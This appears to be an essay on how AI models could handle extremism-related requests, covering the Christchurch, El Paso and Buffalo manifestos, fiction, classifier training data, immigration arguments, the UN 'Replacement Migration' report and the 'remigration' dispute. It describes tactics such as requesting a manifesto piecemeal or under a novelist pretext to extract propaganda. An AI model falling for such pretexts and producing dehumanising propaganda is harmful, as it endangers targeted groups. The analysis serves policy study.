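The views agree, at least roughly, on seven of the thirteen kinds of request. Most teachers, students and reporters would make only these requests, and only someone who supports refusing by topic would refuse them. In each of the other six, the user wants a text that an extremist could post almost unchanged.

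### Explaining the attacks

A neutral account of the El Paso attack should say that a gunman killed 23 people at a Walmart in August 2019, that he meant to frighten Hispanic people, and what sentences he received. It doesn't need to describe his equipment or his route through the building. The model can call him the El Paso gunman. If the user asks for his name, withholding it would achieve very little, since news reports of his sentencing give it.

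It is harder to explain well why the attackers killed. Calling them racists is accurate but explains little. The Christchurch attacker believed that white people were declining in number, that traitors had let this happen, and that Muslims at prayer were therefore part of an invading army. The model should go through these steps in order, say which are true, and show where the reasoning fails. It should also mention the forums and the isolation, because the official inquiries found that ideology was only part of the explanation. A user who has heard only that the theory is hateful will have no reply when somebody shows him accurate census figures, so the model should set out the reasoning even though some people worry that this will make it attractive.

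If a user asks a model to compare the Christchurch, El Paso and Buffalo manifestos, the answer would cover whom each man blamed, whom he attacked, and how much the Buffalo attacker copied. The user might then ask which text was the most effective. A historian would want to know that, and so would someone planning to write another manifesto, but the model can still answer from published research. That research suggests that the Christchurch text has had the most imitators and that the livestream probably had more influence than any manifesto. The model should refuse to explain how the El Paso attacker could have made his text more persuasive.

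For a classroom exercise, a model could supply two short extracts from old propaganda and ask pupils to mark the sentence where a claim about numbers turns into a claim about enemies. Supporters of wide refusal would rather use a leaflet from the 1930s than a passage from the Buffalo manifesto, which is sensible because a pupil could search for the Buffalo passage and find the rest of the document. If the teacher wants her pupils to write propaganda themselves, the model can suggest a harmless subject, such as a campaign against a rival school's lunch menu, which would teach the same techniques. Braddock's experiment on warning people about propaganda gives some reason to expect such lessons to work.

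### A manifesto the user already has

All three views allow a model to summarise a manifesto the user pastes in and attribute its claims to the attacker. The model should also correct the false claims, unless the user is sorting many documents and needs only a description of each.

Most of the Buffalo document concerns the plan of attack, so a summary that kept the original's proportions would be mostly tactics. The model should say that the document contains a section on the attack plan but leave out that section's contents.

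The views differ on translation. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec classes instructions for causing harm as restricted content, which a model may translate if the user supplies it. On Mowshowitz's reading, extremist ideology is neither restricted nor sensitive content, so the translation exception doesn't cover it. Together, these would let a model translate the Buffalo attacker's practical advice but not his opinions about Jews. OpenAI almost certainly didn't intend this, and its rule against facilitating crime would stop the translation for a user who revealed a harmful purpose. For other users, a sensible model would take more care with the practical advice than with the opinions.

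A partial translation often serves the user just as well. A moderator who needs to know whether a post praises the El Paso attacker can use a full account, in reported speech, of what the author claims, whom he praises and what he asks readers to do. A propagandist would have to rewrite that account before posting it. This is a modest obstacle, since he could use free translation software instead, but the moderator loses almost nothing. A court or a historian may need the exact wording, in which case the model could translate the relevant passages next to the original, with comments, to keep the translation tied to the analysis.

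The case for refusing to recite a whole manifesto from memory is stronger. A historian needs an accurate copy, and a model may drop or alter sentences without any sign of it. People with a good reason to read the text are better served by research centres or, in New Zealand, by an exemption from the censors. A recitation would best serve people who want the text immediately and don't much care about its accuracy. Supporters of narrow refusal can fairly reply that these people will find the manifesto elsewhere, but in that case refusing does little harm, and the model can describe the contents in detail instead. None of this applies to quoting a sentence or two in an analysis, as New Zealand's censors did in their ruling.

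### A new manifesto

Only the strict version of narrow refusal would have a model write a new manifesto. The history supports refusing, but less firmly than people often assume. Nobody has measured how many attacks such texts cause, or how much a model's version would add to the effect of existing manifestos. Refusing is easy to justify mainly because few people have a good use for the text.

A model should refuse to write a Great Replacement manifesto even if the call to violence is left out, because that is the easiest part for the user to add. He can write "so we must fight" in a few seconds, but it takes skill to write the pages that make a family at a mosque look like enemy soldiers. It would be more useful to offer help with a different text. For example, if the user is angry that his town has lost its jobs, the model can help him write about that without blaming an ethnic group.

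The same reasoning applies when a user requests the manifesto in parts. A model can write a complaint about wages and housing, which is harmless on its own. If the user then asks for a passage that turns the complaint against Muslims, the model has the earlier messages in its context and should decline. The user keeps the first passage, but an accurate paragraph about wages is of little use to a propagandist.

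### The villain's manifesto

A novelist may want the same text for a character. The companies' policies, including OpenAI's rule on extremism, give her little guidance. Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its rule against impersonating people, but its rule on violent extremism has no such exemption. However, that rule forbids customers to "promote" extremism, and a novelist who plainly presents the character as a villain is not promoting his views, so the policy probably allows her request.

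Fiction is not automatically safe, as the influence of *The Turner Diaries* on killers shows. That novel presents its race war as a triumph, unlike a thriller in which the police catch the killer. But if the thriller includes the killer's manifesto, a reader can still copy it out and post it without the rest of the story.

Few novels need a complete manifesto, though. A detective might read half a page aloud and stop, or the killer's sister might recognise a phrase he used at dinner. Such fragments can show the character's self-pity and the flaws in his reasoning, and they are often better fiction than ten pages of argument. They also depend on the surrounding story, so they would make poor propaganda on their own. A model can give most novelists what they need by offering to write the scene this way.

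Having the model invent the hated group, as supporters of wide refusal might prefer, is a weak safeguard by itself. A user could replace the invented group with a real one in a few edits, much as the Buffalo attacker adapted the Christchurch text.

A user's claim to be a novelist is weak evidence, since anyone can type that. His later requests are better evidence. A novelist is likely to ask for changes to the character or the pace of the scene, while someone who wants propaganda will want the sister and the detective removed, the argument made longer, and the invented group changed to a real one. The model can decline the change that would turn the scene into a manifesto without accusing him of lying.

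The history therefore gives models a reason to refuse to write a complete manifesto that would work outside the novel, but no reason to refuse to write a racist killer as a character or to make him unconvincing. Under the strict version of narrow refusal, the novelist could have the whole document, and some serious novelists would have a use for it. If models refuse to write it, those novelists would have to write it themselves, as novelists did until recently.

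### Examples for a detection system

Researchers who build classifiers to detect propaganda also have a good argument for an exception. They need many examples, and real ones are scarce, even on GIFCT's shared list. A model could write thousands more in an afternoon, in many styles and aimed at many groups.

If those thousands of texts leaked, however, they would match no digital fingerprint, so the platforms would have trouble removing them. They might also make poor training material, because a classifier could learn to recognise the model's style and then miss the El Paso attacker's clumsy four-page manifesto. OpenAI's 2025 rules make no exception for research, so its model would refuse to write them.

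Besides labelling real examples, a model could still write near misses, which are harmless texts that resemble propaganda, such as a news report that quotes the Buffalo attacker, a mosque newsletter warning about a leaflet, or an op-ed for stricter borders. Classifiers badly need these examples because, as Gligorić and colleagues found, they can confuse quoting a statement with asserting it. Because near misses are harmless, a model should be willing to write as many as the researchers want.

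Some researchers will still need new propaganda, for example to test whether a classifier can detect a threat that no real attacker has yet written. A developer could require them to apply for access, as New Zealand does for the Christchurch manifesto and Anthropic does for some work in computer security and the life sciences. This would satisfy many supporters of broad refusal, who object more to the propaganda circulating than to research on it. But approval would be slow, and small teams without university backing might never get it.

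### Arguments about immigration

Most requests that sound like a manifesto come from people who want to argue about immigration, and a model can use the Great Replacement's three claims to decide which requests to refuse. The first claim is that the make-up of the population is changing. A model should help anyone report, project or lament such a change, or argue for policies to slow it. The second claim, that the change is a deliberate plot, is false, and a model can explain why to anyone who asks. The third claim is that the newcomers are enemies. The killings give models the strongest reason to refuse to write text that dehumanises newcomers in this way and urges readers to act on it.

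The history does not justify refusing to write an op-ed for much lower immigration. If a user wants to argue that the United States should admit a quarter as many immigrants as it does now, the model should make the case as well as an honest columnist would, perhaps by citing the wages of low-paid workers, the cost of housing and the right of voters to decide who joins them. It needn't argue the other side unless the user asks. It also shouldn't add a paragraph about the El Paso attack, just as an essay for a higher minimum wage shouldn't mention that the Christchurch attacker wanted one too.

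OpenAI's 2025 Spec allows political writing for a broad audience but not writing designed to manipulate a particular group. In one of its examples, the model declines to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25 by playing on their economic worries. A model following this rule would write the op-ed for a newspaper but refuse a version that played on the fears of elderly white residents of a town with a new mosque. The rule applies equally to a campaign for more immigration.

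The user may also want to call immigration an "invasion". The El Paso attacker used the word, and so do many politicians. A single metaphor in a headline does not make an op-ed propaganda, so a model can use it, perhaps mentioning that some readers will connect the word with the attack. If the article goes on to describe immigrants as soldiers whom the public must drive out, it is making the third claim, and the model should offer to write the argument without that claim.

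The hardest of these requests is for an essay that asserts the whole theory but opposes violence. Falsehood alone is not enough reason to refuse it. Most people would see no harm in a model writing an essay that argues the earth is flat, because no one suffers if a reader believes it. But an essay that falsely accuses Jews of plotting to destroy white people endangers its subjects, as the attacks at Poway and Buffalo show. Adding a sentence against violence at the end would not remove the danger, since the user could delete the sentence and a reader could ignore it.

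The case for refusing is weaker when the essay blames only unnamed elites. Most people who believe that version never harm anyone, so the attacks alone do not justify refusing to write it. But Costello and colleagues found that models can persuade undecided people to believe conspiracy theories, which gives a company a reason to keep its model from arguing for any of them. A company could reasonably choose to allow or refuse this version.

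In both versions the model can set out the believers' argument in its strongest form, attribute it to them, and then answer it, which is close to what many users need. A student preparing for a debate would learn more from this than from an uncorrected essay. A user who wants only the case for the theory will be disappointed, but he can still get the best honest argument for the demographic claim.

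### The United Nations report on "replacement migration"

*Replacement Migration*, a report released by the UN Population Division in March 2000, is a good test of this line. It calculated how much immigration various countries would need to offset low birth rates and ageing. "Replacement" here means making up for the births and workers that a population lacks, but believers in the Great Replacement have long cited the title as a confession.

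The report compares six scenarios up to 2050 for eight countries, Europe and the European Union. Its summary says the scenarios are "not meant to be recommendations in any way". The American figures are particularly hard to reconcile with a plot. The United States would have needed about 6.4 million migrants over fifty years to keep its population from shrinking, but the UN's ordinary projection already included 38 million. South Korea would have needed 5.1 billion migrants to keep its ratio of working-age to older people constant, not far short of the world's population at the time. The report calls the results of that scenario "totally unrealistic" and notes that most countries could keep the ratio steady by raising the upper limit of working age to about 75.

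Some of the United Nations' findings on replacement migration support an argument about cultural change. According to its press release *New Report on Replacement Migration Issued by UN Population Division* (2000), if Japan, Germany and Italy admitted enough migrants to keep their working-age populations from shrinking, immigrants who arrived after 1995 and their descendants would make up between 30 and 39 per cent of the population by 2050. Someone who opposes immigration can fairly cite this as a reason to raise the retirement age instead.

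Respectable critics objected to the report from the start. Population Reference Bureau's *The Flap Over Replacement Migration* describes a meeting at which the Oxford demographer David Coleman complained that the UN report relied on numbers alone and ignored the effects on social cohesion. Joseph Chamie, who headed the UN division, said that Jean-Marie Le Pen's National Front saw the report as "a recipe for cultural genocide". The party treated the report's calculation as a plan. Coleman's complaint is an ordinary objection to the report's method, and a model should be able to argue it at length.

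More recently, David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the report as a statistical exercise with "absolutely no stance on the policy" (Kelemen, 2026, *Under Trump, State Department language on migration echoes that of white nationalists*). He is right that it recommends no level of immigration, but it does urge governments to reassess their policies, including those on replacement migration, and calls population decline "inevitable" without replacement migration. Even a reader who is not a conspiracy theorist could take that as encouragement. The report's method is ordinary demography, and Gomes, Malheiros and colleagues have since updated it with a less rigid definition of working age.

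By the distinction above, the report makes only the first claim. It contains no secret plan, since the UN published it with a press release, and it treats migrants as workers and residents rather than enemies. A model should summarise it, translate it and help people attack its assumptions. If a user asks whether it proves that the UN is replacing Europeans, the model should explain what "replacement" means in the report and give some of the figures. An essay that presents the report as evidence of a plot would need to show that somebody adopted one of its scenarios as policy, and the report doesn't show that.

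GPAHE found that one of the San Diego attackers listed the report among "Important Books". A model should treat the report no differently because of this, since an attacker's interest in a population projection does not make it propaganda. But a classifier trained on manifestos might learn to flag the title and block requests from demography students.

### The dispute over "remigration"

The word "remigration" is harder to judge because the United States government and white nationalists each use it for their own policies. In May 2025 the State Department planned an Office of Remigration as part of a reorganisation, according to Axios' *State Department seeks to create "Office of Remigration" in restructuring* (2025). Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS social media accounts, State Department promote remigration* records two posts from the Department of Homeland Security later that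 year, one reading only "Remigrate" and the other calling for "Remigration now".

In May 2026 the United States skipped a United Nations forum on migration and then rejected its declaration. VOA's *The United States Rejects Mass Migration*, an editorial from the government's international broadcaster, quotes the State Department as saying that its goal is "not to 'manage' migration, but to foster remigration". The department accused the UN of promoting "replacement immigration" and, according to GB News' *US blows lid on UN 'replacement' plot*, promised to support "remigration - not replacement migration". NPR's *What was Gregory Bovino doing at a 'remigration' conference in Portugal?* (2026) reports that the White House also posted an image that month of the president above the crossed-out words "replacement migration", with "remigration" in larger letters.

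Critics object to the word because of Martin Sellner, the Austrian activist and former neo-Nazi who popularized it. According to NPR, he wants to expel most people of color from Europe in three stages, starting with undocumented immigrants, then people who have visas or residence permits, and finally citizens he considers "unassimilable". He has said that he deliberately spread the term by repeating it in books, videos and demonstrations. Bier told Kelemen that he and the far right both read the State Department's statement as "an endorsement of ethnic cleansing". *How Identitarian Rhetoric Is Reshaping U.S. Migration Diplomacy*, from the University of California institute IGCC, traces the department's language to the identitarians, a movement that wants to protect white cultural identity from multiculturalism.

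The administration's defenders say critics are reading too much into a plain word. *Trump Goon’s Dictionary Comeback Blows Up in Her Face* (Brancolini, 2026) quotes the White House spokesperson Lauren Bis: "Remigrate literally means to migrate back." Bis said the government was enforcing the law by returning people who were in the country illegally. She also cited the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which also lists a second meaning, "the forcible return of immigrants and often their descendants". According to Brancolini, senior officials had warned about the word's history before the department adopted it. Those warnings make it hard to believe the choice was innocent, but they don't show that the government intends to carry out Sellner's programme.

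If a user asks what remigration means, the model should give the official meaning, Sellner's meaning, and why people disagree about which one the government means. Both sides have some evidence, so the model should not settle the dispute by treating the word as either neutral or forbidden.

Whether a model should argue for remigration depends on which policy the user means. Governments routinely deport people who have no legal right to stay, and paying migrants who choose to go home is also an ordinary proposal. A model should write for or against either, whatever the user calls it. It should not argue for expelling citizens because of their ancestry. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI has its model write an advertisement for a roommate but leave out the user's instruction to exclude white people, and excluding non-white citizens from their own country is more serious than excluding someone from a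 flat. If the user doesn't specify a policy, the model can argue for the one that the White House describes and say so in a sentence.

The claims about the UN need similar care. The State Department's spokesperson, Tommy Pigott, told Kelemen that the UN's role in "funding, organizing and facilitating mass immigration" was beyond dispute, but he gave no examples. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, replied that UN officials want migration to be legal and safe, and have no "grand redesign of the world population" in mind. Anyone can check the UN agencies' spending to see whether they helped people travel to the border. The conspiracy theory is the further claim that they did so to replace Americans. The John Birch Society, a right-wing advocacy group, welcomed the department's statement as showing that the Great Replacement is UN policy, but the statement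 does not establish that. A model summarising the statement should report its wording and both interpretations, without presenting either the conspiracy theory or the accusation of ethnic cleansing as settled fact.

Official use of these words limits what a company can sensibly refuse. A model that declined to translate or defend a State Department announcement because a San Diego attacker also wrote about replacement would be refusing to help with domestic politics, which the attacks don't justify. They do justify refusing to write a post, whoever asks for it, that calls the people due for removal vermin or soldiers and urges readers to deal with them.

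### Users who say the attackers were right

A user who says the Christchurch attacker was right has usually not asked for anything, so there is nothing to refuse. In a comparable example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user says he wants to shoot someone. OpenAI prefers a calm reply that suggests talking to someone he trusts. It considers a bare refusal a minor fault and an offer to help him get a gun a serious one.

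The user may mean that the attacker was right about birth rates, about a plot, or about killing people. A model can find out by asking what the user found convincing. OpenAI's rule against questioning users covers only questions that decide whether the model will refuse, so it allows this one. The model should say plainly that the murders were wrong, concede whatever is true about population change, and dispute the rest with evidence. It should not soften its disagreement to keep the user talking, as some of the companion chatbots did in ISD's tests. It also should not recite a warning about extremism and end the conversation, because the user can easily find a forum where people will agree with him.

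Approval of an attack is a weak sign that someone will carry one out, since most people who express it never do. Much stronger signs include a chosen place or date, access to weapons, a wish for fame and talk of suicide, particularly when several appear together. A user who mentions several of these needs urgent help, and the company may have to involve its own staff or the police.

If a user who has praised the Christchurch attacker asks for an op-ed in favour of lower immigration, the model should probably write it, because the text would be the same whoever requested it and readers could judge its arguments for themselves. If he instead asks when Friday prayers end at the mosque in his town, the model should decline, even though it would normally tell anyone and the mosque probably publishes the time on its website. All three views support this refusal, since even under the narrowest,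 a model should not help someone choose a time to attack.
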